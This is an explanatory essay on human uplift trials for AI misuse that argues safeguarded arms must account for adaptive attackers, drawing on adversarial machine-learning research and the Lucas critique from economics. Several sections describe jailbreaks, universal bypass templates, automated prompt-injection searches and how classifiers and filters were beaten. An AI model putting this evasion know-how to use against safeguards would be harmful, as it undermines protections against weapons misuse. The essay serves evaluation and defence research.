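# Adaptive attackers and static safeguards in human uplift evaluations

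## Uplift trials and the arm that uses a safeguarded model

A human uplift trial measures how much an AI model improves people's performance on a task that stands in for misuse. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into groups, give one group the model and another only ordinary tools such as internet search, and compare how well each group does to calculate the improvement, or uplift. Most published trials concern biology, because AI developers and governments worry that a chatbot could guide an untrained person through work that used to require an expert, including making a biological weapon.

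Publicly available models usually come with safeguards against misuse, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or closing the accounts of people who keep making them. When participants use a model with safeguards, their scores depend partly on what the model can do and partly on what they do after it refuses. A real attacker may probe for weeks, swap methods with other people or try a different model, which most paid volunteers with two days and an instruction sheet won't do. Researchers haven't settled how to run trials whose results still hold for attackers who adapt, though people in computer security and macroeconomics faced versions of this problem long before chatbots.

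Organisations use the word "uplift" inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives some examples: the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK AI Safety Institute to help for bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, to changes between versions of a model. For misuse, the most useful definition is in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), which counts only the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. Under this definition, a model that recites dangerous text provides no uplift if anyone could find the text as quickly with a search engine, even when the transcript looks alarming.

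Cheaper kinds of test lack that comparison with existing tools. A benchmark puts a fixed set of questions to the model, with no user involved. In red-teaming, testers attack the model to draw out harmful output, and they generally stop once they get it, without checking whether anyone could have used it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, classes uplift trials separately from both because they study the effect on people. Developers' own rules also refer to this effect. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company's policy requires stronger protections once Anthropic can no longer rule out that a model would significantly help people with a basic science background to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

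### Participants, tasks and scores

Most trials recruit novices because the fear is that AI will increase the number of people who could attempt an attack. The largest laboratory trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, and paid them by the hour to attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Other trials take place entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) had 57 novices answer hard biology questions and solve coding problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

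Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless proxy tasks that require similar skills. Hong and colleagues set five pieces of laboratory work, beginning with accurate pipetting, that together resemble the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. Written proxies, in which participants draft a plan or answer questions about one step of a process, are cheaper but don't test manual skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on a pilot at Los Alamos, describes manual skill as often a bigger barrier than knowledge for an untrained person. It is hard to check how well any proxy predicts performance on the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first testing whether scores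 on a proxy predict scores on similar harmless tasks, and only then extending the inference to the dangerous one.

For written work, experts usually grade against a rubric prepared in advance, ideally without knowing which participants had the model. In the laboratory, much of the scoring relies on instruments. In the Boston trial, two couriers carried coded samples to the assessors who measured cell counts or DNA purity, so the assessors could not tell which group a sample came from.

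Even then, the way results are coded can hide participants' mistakes. On the DNA assembly task, Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 of the 60 model users who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many had requested the right pieces along with several wrong ones. Only 29 ended up using a combination and a method that could have worked. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues partly blame bad advice from mid-2025 models, including mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. They expect that a trial with newer models could find more uplift, so any uplift figure applies only to the models tested and the date of the trial.

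The last step is to calculate uplift from the average scores. Vaccaro and colleagues favour a ratio, the average score of people with the model divided by the average score of people without it, so that 1 means no uplift and 2 means a doubling. A ratio is easy to compare across tasks, but it becomes very large when the group without the model scores close to zero. Subtracting one average from the other avoids this problem. Differences can also be added together, which helps when a trial has more than two groups.

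### Three arms and three differences

A trial's arms are groups of participants, defined by the tools they may use. The control arm has no AI model, usually just internet search. This is harder to arrange now that search engines show AI summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network, but four of their 76 control participants still reported using them occasionally. The helpful-only arm has a version of the model without safeguards, which answers every request. The safeguarded arm has the model with its safeguards in place.

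Many trials have only two arms, and the second often uses a model closer to helpful-only. The models in the Boston trial, for instance, ran without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges), although switching those off does not undo a model's training to refuse. Anthropic has run a small trial with all three arms. Each arm had eight people, who spent up to 16 hours planning how to acquire a virus.

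Suppose a trial of this kind produced the following scores out of 100. The numbers are invented.

| Arm | Tools | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Internet search | 20 |
| Safeguarded | Internet search and the model with its safeguards | 30 |
| Helpful-only | Internet search and the model without safeguards | 60 |

The helpful-only mean minus the control mean is the model's uplift without safeguards, here 40 points. The safeguarded mean minus the control mean is the uplift that remains with safeguards, 10 points. The helpful-only mean minus the safeguarded mean is the reduction due to safeguards, 30 points, or three quarters of the uplift without them.

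All three figures are rough estimates because each arm has only eight people. A trial that finds no statistically significant difference between the safeguarded and control arms may have been too small to detect one, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to conclude that no uplift remains. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test instead, which supports a claim of safety only if the data show that the difference lies within limits set beforehand. They also recommend trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm.

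The table's other weakness, which a larger sample would not fix, is that the safeguarded arm's score of 30 depends on what participants do when the model refuses. The scores of 20 and 60 do not, because participants in those arms rarely or never meet a refusal. If participants in the safeguarded arm give up at the first refusal and go back to searching the web, the arm might score 22. If the organisers give everyone a reliable way past the safeguards on the first morning, it might score 50. The apparent reduction due to safeguards would be 38 points in the first case and 10 in the second, even though the model and its safeguards are identical.

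### What the safeguards consist of

A modern safeguard has several separate layers. The first is refusal training, in which developers tune the model before release on examples of good behaviour and on people's preferences between answers, until it declines dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) notes that this training is limited because it changes the model's behaviour without removing its knowledge.

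Input and output classifiers are models that check the user's messages and the main model's replies in real time, and block the exchange if either looks dangerous. If they are set too strictly, they also block legitimate biologists. Offline monitoring covers the same conversations afterwards. Because no user is waiting for a reply, the provider can run slower and stronger classifiers and look for patterns across messages, such as repeated probing. Account bans cut off users flagged by monitoring, though they may try to return under another name. Once the provider learns of a weakness, it can patch it, often by retraining the classifiers on examples of the attack. Anthropic expects simple repairs to take between one and ten days, and new kinds of defence weeks or months.

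Developers combine these measures because each one misses some dangerous requests, and they hope that different measures miss different requests. If two measures each miss 10% of dangerous requests and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. If both miss the same requests, the second measure adds nothing and 10% still get through. An attacker who searches for requests that get past both measures pushes the rate towards 10%, which is one reason defences tend to do worse in tests with adaptive attacks than in tests with a fixed list of requests.

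### Bypasses, and why universal ones matter more

A bypass, usually called a "jailbreak", is a way to get a model to answer requests its safeguards should block. It may work for one question and fail on the next. A universal bypass works for most requests in a domain, so whoever has it can reuse it.

The distinction between a single break-in and sustained access matters because a weapons project needs more than one answer. Anthropic's threat model assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, with follow-up questions whenever something goes wrong. The company acknowledges that a shorter exchange might sometimes be enough, but considers this less likely. In a public challenge on an earlier version of its classifiers, Anthropic asked red-teamers to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. On the first question, 339 people got past the classifiers,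 but only the four who got answers to all eight showed anything like the sustained access a long project needs.

Finding a universal bypass may take rare skill, but using one may take very little once it is published, so Anthropic ranks publicly known universal bypasses as the most important threat to its safeguards. For a bypass to pose this threat, it must also leave the model's abilities largely intact, because getting past a safeguard can make the answer worse. On seven of the eight challenge questions, red-teamers' successful answers scored lower on a rubric of relevant details than answers from a helpful-only model. Some of that gap is an artefact of red-teamers moving on as soon as they reached the passing mark. Still, a participant with a working bypass may get less help than one in the helpful-only arm.

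### OpenAI's 2024 study

The best-known early trial shows how easily the choice of model can be confounded with other factors. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use internet search alone and half to use internet search plus GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Everyone answered five written questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the idea to its release. Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the questions and graded the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model. Each question was about a different biological agent so that the answers would not combine into a usable plan.

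GPT-4 raised mean accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The two groups used different models, so the difference of 0.63 points doesn't show that experts get more out of a model than students do. The experts with AI access had a research-only GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students with AI access had the standard version, equivalent to the one OpenAI sold to developers as gpt-4-0613, with its refusals in place. The experts therefore had a helpful-only arm and the students a safeguarded one, and neither group had both. The difference could come from expertise, from refusals, or from other quirks of the research version, which tended to write longer lists and cite more sources, and the design cannot separate these causes. OpenAI also declined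 to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups, but its reason was that the students were older and more experienced than it had intended.

A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of student conversations and about 1% of expert ones. An automated count by GPT-4 gave a narrower gap, with 28 refusals to students and 17 to experts. Both counts include some technical errors. OpenAI observed that students with the standard model spent appreciable time trying to work around its safety mechanisms. Their training before the study had covered common jailbreaks.

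Sessions lasted at most five hours, but the median student finished in a little over three, and only two of the 100 participants ran out of time. Time was therefore probably not what stopped most students from pressing harder. They could hand in a questionnaire with incomplete answers. A person set on causing harm can't finish that way, and may come back the next day with a new idea. OpenAI let each student decide how hard to push, which is a reasonable way to observe students but a poor guide to what a determined attacker would achieve. Anyone who adds a safeguarded arm to a trial has to decide in advance what participants should be able to do when the model refuses, and for how long.

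## Why machine learning defences must be tested against adaptive attacks

Researchers who study attacks on machine learning systems also had to decide what a test attacker may do, and at first they restricted the attacker too much. Much of their work concerned image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Many papers proposed defences and reported that known attacks failed against them, but other researchers soon broke most of these defences with attacks designed specifically for them.

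*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. If the developers change the defence after the test, testers have to attack the new version. In a static evaluation, the tester chooses the attacks before seeing the defence and does not change them in response to it.

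An attack is adaptive if its designer took the defence being tested into account, even if every technique in it is old. A strong or new attack doesn't necessarily meet this condition. Leading attacks were tuned on the defences that existed when they were written, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that, with default settings, such attacks may work poorly or fail against a new defence. Adding more old attacks to the test doesn't help much, especially if they are near copies that fail for the same reason.

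An attacker can also adapt during a conversation with a chatbot. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses a second language model as the attacker, which writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises the prompt. People in an uplift trial do something similar when they reword a question the model has refused, so a safeguarded arm usually includes some adaptation even if the organisers did not plan for it.

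### Kerckhoffs's principle

The usual assumption in security is that the attacker knows how the defence works. It goes back to the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and outsiders can often work them out by experiment. A developer can quickly replace a leaked key, but has to start again if the security depended on keeping the design secret.

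Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They allow a defender to keep small secrets if they are easy to replace and an attacker can't extract them by querying the system. For example, a defender could keep random numbers secret if they are freshly drawn for each query, but not a fixed random number added to every output, because an attacker could find it by subtraction.

### Why a fixed test understates attack success

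Let $A$ be the set of strategies that the threat model allows, and let $s(a)$ be the share of attempts on which strategy $a$ gets past the defence. A static evaluation with one fixed attack $a_0$ measures $s(a_0)$. Robustness depends on the best strategy available to the attacker, and since $a_0$ is only one member of the set,

$$s(a_0) \le \max_{a \in A} s(a).$$

Apart from sampling error, a fixed test can understate the success rate of the best possible attack but can't overstate it. This is also true of a list of 100 fixed attacks, because the best attack on the list can't do better than the best possible attack. Reporting the average over the list instead of the best result lowers the figure further.

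The inequality holds as long as the attacker in question could also use the test attack. This condition matters for uplift trials. If testers use something that real attackers lack, such as access to the model's internal calculations, their result can overstate what those attackers could achieve.

An adaptive test also gives only a lower bound on the maximum attack success rate, because it measures the best attack that somebody thought of. This bound is usually much closer to the maximum than a static test's. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to break a defence, while its developers have to show that no attack can succeed. Mathematical proofs can show this for some image defences, though generally only for a specific set of pictures and small changes to them.

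Random testing can miss failures that an attacker could find by searching for them. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker who searches for a failing input may find one quickly.

It also matters whether the attacker must use the same strategy for every request. Suppose that one bypass works on half of the dangerous requests in a domain and a second works on the other half. Each has a success rate of 50%, but a person who has both can get every request answered. In symbols, with $x$ standing for a request and the bar for an average over requests,

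$$\max_{a}\ \overline{s(a,x)} \;\le\; \overline{\max_{a}\ s(a,x)}.$$

The left side is the success of the best single strategy, which is what people seek when they want a universal bypass. The right side is the success of someone who picks the best strategy for each request. Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting the right side, using the best attack on each image.

Suppose a developer collects 100 published bypasses and builds a filter that blocks 99 of them. The hundredth gets through, but the model's answer is too garbled to use. The developer reports that the filter stops 99% of attacks. This static score could be far from the truth, because the filter was tested only on bypasses the developer had collected before building it.

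An attacker knows that the developer built the filter from published bypasses, so they try requests that look unlike any of them. The first 19 attempts fail, but the attacker learns something from each about what triggers the filter. The twentieth works, and the same approach then works for 90% of the attacker's requests. If the developer adds the new strategy to the list, the filter blocks 99 attacks out of 101, and the reported block rate falls from 99% to 98%.

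*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) states as an informal theorem that, for any proposed attack, it is possible to build a non-robust defence that stops that attack. For example, a filter that memorised all 100 bypasses in a test set would get a perfect score on that test.

### Image defences, 2018 to 2020

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed, without mathematical proof, that their defences were robust against attackers with full access to the model. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of the defences completely and one partially, while staying within each paper's own threat model.

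Strong attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, a calculation that shows how to change each pixel to push the classifier towards a mistake. All seven defences made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or a step with no usable derivative. Standard attacks then stalled, and the developers took this as evidence of robustness, although the adversarial examples were still there. Athalye and colleagues found them by approximating the missing gradient or averaging over the randomness. One defence randomly resized and padded each picture. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a broader one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran an attack that accounted for all the randomness, and accuracy fell to zero.

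The claims made for the other two defences held up. Both used adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to classify the altered pictures correctly. The better of the two still labelled 47% of pictures correctly under attack, which is far from secure but roughly what its developers had claimed.

By 2020 nearly all papers proposing defences included an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented every one, even though almost all of the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. Some had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without changing it to fit their own defence, and others had given their attack the wrong goal.

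One case was subtle enough that Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to hold. The defence used a separate detector for each type of image, and its developers had tested it by trying to fool all the detectors at once, although an attacker only has to fool the detector for the label the classifier gives. When the attack was corrected to do this, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another.

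Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences for variety, so their result doesn't show what share of all defences would fail. But they didn't drop any after seeing the results, and all thirteen failed, which makes it hard to trust a developer's own adaptive test. A developer who has spent months on a defence may also not be the best person to break it.

They concluded that people must design adaptive attacks by hand. The best automated tool of the time had been run on four of the same defences, and it only partly broke two that their own attacks broke completely. This conclusion has held up less well than the rest of the paper. Automated attacks on chatbots have since become much better, and *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write the code to break published image defences on their own.

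### Language model defences in 2025

Developers of language model defences largely went back to static evaluations, often using lists of bypasses that had worked on older models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve of these defences, each with a method they thought likely to work against it. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the developers of most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero.

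One method Nasr and colleagues used was an automated search. A language model proposes an attack, a scoring program rates the result, and the language model uses the ratings to write better attacks, for up to 800 tries. They applied it to prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the search and one fixed attack template each succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

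| Defence | How it works | Fixed template | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30 | 100 |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28 | 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21 | 95 |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15 | 90 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26 | 94 |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28 | 90 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0 | 71 |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time and compares its actions | 0 | 89 |

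The search got past PIGuard in 71% of cases and MELON in 89%, while the fixed template never got past either. When the search succeeded on this model, it typically needed fewer than 50 tries. Static evaluation was even less informative for a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, because the fixed template never worked on it, even without a defence. The test therefore could not have distinguished a good defence from a useless one. The search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence and in 47% to 81% with one.

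MELON also provides a test of Kerckhoffs's principle, since it relies partly on the attacker not knowing about its second run. On a third model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Secrecy helped a little, but the defence was insecure even when its design was secret.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote prompt injections by hand, watched what the model did and tried again, without knowing whether a defence was in place. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

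The main limitation for uplift trials is that only two of the twelve defences were tested against bypasses, where the user is the attacker. The other ten were tested against prompt injections. The automated attacks beat each of those two at least 96% of the time, but two research defences are a small sample, and neither is the kind of layered system that large developers now put around their models.

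### A defence that held up better

The best evidence on layered systems comes from a developer, Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's newer classifiers, which judge each reply together with the request that prompted it. The older ones judged the two separately, so attackers could get a reply through by disguising it so that it made sense only alongside the request. In the new system, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier.

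Anthropic recruited people to attack the system by trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nobody found an attack that did this for all eight. Testers of the older system had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts.

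The improvement is probably real, but a count of one weakness is too small to be sure. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up between three and four weaknesses on average, and if weaknesses arrive independently, there is about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. Cunningham and colleagues also report that an intermediate version of the system survived the same kind of test, but experts outside the programme later found several universal bypasses using automated tools and considerable effort. In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* an automated attack that got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

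Even so, hundreds of thousands of attempts is far more than the 50 or so that beat PIGuard and MELON, though whether the difference counts as security depends on the attacker.

### What the worst case says about a novice

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a great deal of computing power, and their stated aim is to find out whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. Athalye and colleagues likewise hold that a defence is no more robust than another just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. This suits a researcher who wants to know whether an idea works, but an uplift trial measures what a person of limited skill achieves in limited time. For that person, whether a safeguard takes an hour or six months to break may decide the outcome.

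Carlini and colleagues accept that a test's method should depend on its purpose. They say that testing a spam filter against outsiders who can't see the model is very different from testing a self-driving car's vision system for its worst possible failure. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) goes further and treats tests with completely unconstrained attackers as sanity checks, since such attackers can get past almost any defence.

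The worst case probably overstates what a novice would do, because a novice has fewer strategies to choose from and may not find the best of them. Some test attacks also use information that a novice wouldn't have. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters, their search received the filter's confidence score after each try, whereas a chatbot user normally sees only a refusal.

The competition results show a wide gap between the best attacker and the typical attempt. Somebody succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, but most submissions failed. In the challenge with MELON, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of the six models. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the automated search. These people had chosen to enter a hacking competition, so the average biology student would presumably do even worse. Nasr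 and colleagues themselves consider filters useful for blocking some unsophisticated attackers.

A novice who gets past a safeguard may also get worse answers, as red-teamers seemed to in Anthropic's public challenge. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this by making models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers, then using eight types of bypass to get answers anyway. Some bypasses hardly affected accuracy, but the worst reduced it by 92% on mathematics. However, better models lose less. Zhu and colleagues tried 28 bypasses on Anthropic's models and found an average loss on multiple-choice questions of 33.1% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7% for the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6. In a preliminary experiment with a longer task that required the model to act by itself, Opus 4.6 lost 40%, so the penalty may last longer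 for the extended work that a weapons project would need, though it would be unwise to count on this.

The more serious reply is that novices don't have to find their own universal bypasses, which is why Anthropic is concerned about published ones. All 28 in the study by Zhu and colleagues were templates, so the user only has to insert a question, in some cases after encoding it. Most came from experienced professional testers. In the competition, the participants as a group beat every scenario, but nobody who tried them all did, so a group that shared its successes would beat more scenarios than any of its members.

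Expert methods could reach novices, but nobody in these studies measured how often they do. The professional testers gave their templates to Anthropic, not to the public, and the competition's prizes discouraged sharing. A developer may also retrain its safeguards before a method spreads. Still, a novice's results in a trial are provisional because a method could spread. If someone published a reliable bypass a month after the invented trial described earlier, participants in the safeguarded arm who had given up at the first refusal could go from 22 points to 50 without becoming any more skilled.

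## The Lucas critique: behaviour that changes when policy changes

What a participant does after a refusal depends on the safeguard they face, and may change when the developer replaces it. Macroeconomists had a similar problem with government policy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that the statistical models then used to advise governments could not compare policies, because people would behave differently under a new policy. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

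*Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) recounts how Lucas's colleague Thomas Sargent explained the idea with football. If the offside rule changes, players change how they play. A statistician who has recorded where forwards stood under the old rule can't work out the effect of a new rule by assuming they will keep standing there.

### The argument, premise by premise

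Lucas criticised models made up of equations that economists had fitted to past data. One equation might give household spending at each level of income, and another might give firms' investment at each tax rate. Lucas started from the premise that such equations summarise decision rules, meaning how people and firms choose what to do.

Lucas assumed, as economists usually do, that each person's decision rule is the best response to their situation, including the policy they expect. A household that expects a tax cut to last will spend more of it than one that expects the cut to end next year. If the government changes its policy, the best response changes, which changes the decision rules and therefore the fitted equations. Economists therefore can't rely on estimates made under the old policy to predict the results of a new one.

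In symbols, economists had been using a model of the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t).$$

Here $y_t$ is the state of the economy in period $t$, $x_t$ is the government's action, such as a tax rate, and $\varepsilon_t$ stands for chance events. The parameter $\theta$ describes behaviour, for example the share of extra income that households spend. Economists estimated $\theta$ from past data, put different series of government actions into the model, and compared the results.

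Lucas instead described a policy as a rule with its own parameter, $\lambda$. This might be how sharply the central bank raises interest rates when inflation goes up. Because behaviour depends on the rule, the model becomes

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta(\lambda), \varepsilon_t).$$

When $\lambda$ changes, the government acts differently and people change their behaviour in response. The older method counted only the first effect. It would give the right answer if $\theta$ were policy-invariant, meaning it stayed the same when the policy changed. Lucas called this an extreme assumption, because it requires people's expectations to stay the same while the thing they are predicting changes.

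The error can be large. Economists had estimated the effect of investment tax credits by treating each credit as permanent, although governments often use temporary credits to get firms to invest sooner. Lucas calculated that a credit that firms expect to be brief could increase the capital they want about seven times as much as a permanent one would. In a more realistic case, where the credit is absent for five years on average and then lasts one year, the ratio was about 4.5.

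In an uplift trial, $\lambda$ would be the safeguard and $\theta$ would describe what people do when the model refuses, such as how often they reword a request and how soon they give up. In the earlier invented trial, the safeguarded arm's score is therefore the only one of the three that can change when the safeguard changes.

### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published British data showing that wages had tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Many economists took this relationship, the Phillips curve, to mean that a government could have lower unemployment if it accepted more inflation. *Lucas Critique* (Ljungqvist, 2018) describes this inference as a classic example of the mistake.

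Lucas explained how the curve could appear in the data without governments having any such choice. A firm that sees the price of its product rise can't immediately tell whether customers want more of that product or all prices are rising. It would like to produce more only in the first case. When prices in general rise faster than expected, many firms mistake the increase for extra demand and raise output. Inflation they expect has no such effect.

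Suppose that output, measured as a percentage above or below its normal level, is half of unexpected inflation:

$$\text{output} = 0.5 \times (\text{actual inflation} - \text{expected inflation}).$$

Inflation has averaged 2% for years, with unpredictable ups and downs, so firms expect 2%. In years when inflation happens to reach 4%, output is 1% above normal. In years when it falls to zero, output is 1% below. An economist who fits a line to these data without knowing what firms expect gets

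$$\text{output} = 0.5 \times \text{actual inflation} - 1.$$

This line fits the past perfectly. The government sees it and decides to keep inflation at 4%, hoping to keep output 1% above normal.

| Situation | Actual inflation | Expected inflation | Output predicted by the fitted line | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, average year | 2% | 2% | Normal | Normal |
| Old policy, high-inflation year | 4% | 2% | 1% above | 1% above |
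| New policy, before firms notice | 4% | 2% | 1% above | 1% above |
| New policy, after firms notice | 4% | 4% | 1% above | Normal |

Once firms expect 4% inflation, the government has higher inflation and no extra output. If $\lambda$ is the average inflation rate the government aims for, the constant term in the fitted line is $\theta(\lambda) = -0.5\lambda$. It was $-1$ under the old policy and is $-2$ under the new one.

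The slope of 0.5 stayed the same in this example, but it may also change. In Lucas's model it equals

$$b\,\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2},$$

where $\tau^2$ measures how much individual prices vary around the general level, $\sigma^2$ measures how much the general level varies unexpectedly, and $b$ is how strongly firms respond to a price rise that they believe is specific to their product. If all three equal 1, the slope is 0.5. If a new policy makes inflation more erratic and raises $\sigma^2$ to 3, the slope falls to 0.25, because firms learn that a higher price usually doesn't mean extra demand.

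### Forecasting the next quarter and comparing policies

In the table, the fitted line still gives the right answer until firms notice the new policy. Lucas accepted that the large economic models forecast well a few quarters ahead. He observed that forecasters often refitted their equations, made little use of data from before 1947, and shifted the equations up or down to correct recent errors. These adjustments let them keep up with gradual changes in $\theta$ without knowing what caused them.

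That is often enough to forecast next quarter under a policy that isn't changing much. But it doesn't help predict how $\theta$ would change under a different policy, which someone comparing policies needs to know. Lucas therefore thought his critique mattered only occasionally for short-term forecasts but was fundamental for comparing policies.

Lucas also thought it unsafe to ignore the problem when looking only a few quarters ahead. Some policies change behaviour at once, such as an income tax surcharge that the government announces as temporary. In the invented example, if firms believed an announcement that inflation would now be 4%, the extra output would never appear.

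The same distinction applies to trials. If a developer tests its current safeguard on people who resemble its users, the result may be a fair guide to what those users will do next month. But using the same participants' behaviour to calculate how much a stricter safeguard would help is the kind of comparison Lucas warned about.

### How much behaviour changes in practice

The economists whose models Lucas criticised, mostly Keynesians, largely accepted his logic but doubted that it mattered much. Goutsmedt and colleagues quote Franco Modigliani, who did not object in principle to taking people's reactions into account, only to how Lucas's allies applied the idea. Edmond Malinvaud argued that people consider changes in economic policy only when the changes affect them directly. Younger Keynesians tested their models on data from the 1970s and concluded that the parameters had not shifted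 as Lucas described.

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and recorded the evidence each one gave. They found virtually no empirical support for the critique, and numerous studies that contradicted it for particular economic relationships.

One explanation is that behaviour does change, but by too little to matter. Rudebusch (2002) investigated this in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, using simulated economies in which people look ahead and the central bank changes its policy halfway through, by about as much as the US Federal Reserve had done. The critique is true by construction in these economies. Rudebusch fitted the simulated data with a standard model that ignores expectations, then used the Chow test, a common statistical test, to look for a change in the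 model's parameters.

The test gives a false alarm about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. In the simulations with a real change, it raised the alarm in a median of 6% of cases and never in more than 16%. The estimated parameters had moved only modestly, so Rudebusch concluded that the effect was real but small for these policy changes. The effect was larger when he made the economy about twice as sensitive to interest rates.

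Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, blamed the test instead. The Chow test assumes that a model's random errors are equally variable before and after a change of policy, but the change can alter that variability as well as the model's parameters. In their simulations, which included a change of policy, the standard test detected a change in the output equation 3% of the time and in the inflation equation 9% of the time. When they corrected for the unequal variability, these figures rose to 17% and 45%.

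They then applied both tests to American data from 1960 to 2005. The corrected test found changes in the equations for output, inflation and interest rates. They dated these changes to between 1980 and 1983, soon after the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker became much tougher on inflation. The standard test missed the changes in the output and inflation equations. The timing fits Lucas's argument, but other things also changed in the early 1980s, and a test for a break can't identify its cause.

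The two papers disagree partly because they simulated different policy changes. Lubik and Surico's main simulation starts with a central bank that responds too weakly to inflation to keep the economy stable, a case Rudebusch excluded. When they simulated a milder change, even the corrected test detected it only 16% of the time for output and 23% for inflation. So Lucas's logic can be correct while the size of the effect varies between policy changes. Lucas and Sargent later wrote, in a passage Rudebusch quotes, that whether a model's parameters stay the same when policy changes is an empirical question.

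How much attackers change their behaviour when safeguards change is also an empirical question. They may hardly respond to a minor adjustment to a classifier, but might switch to a different method or model when they meet a new kind of defence. Rudebusch warns that a relationship which held under past policies may still fail under a policy unlike any of them, and new kinds of safeguard often have no close precedent. Small trials won't settle the question, because if economists can miss a real change in decades of data, a trial with eight people in each arm could easily miss one too.

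### Performative prediction

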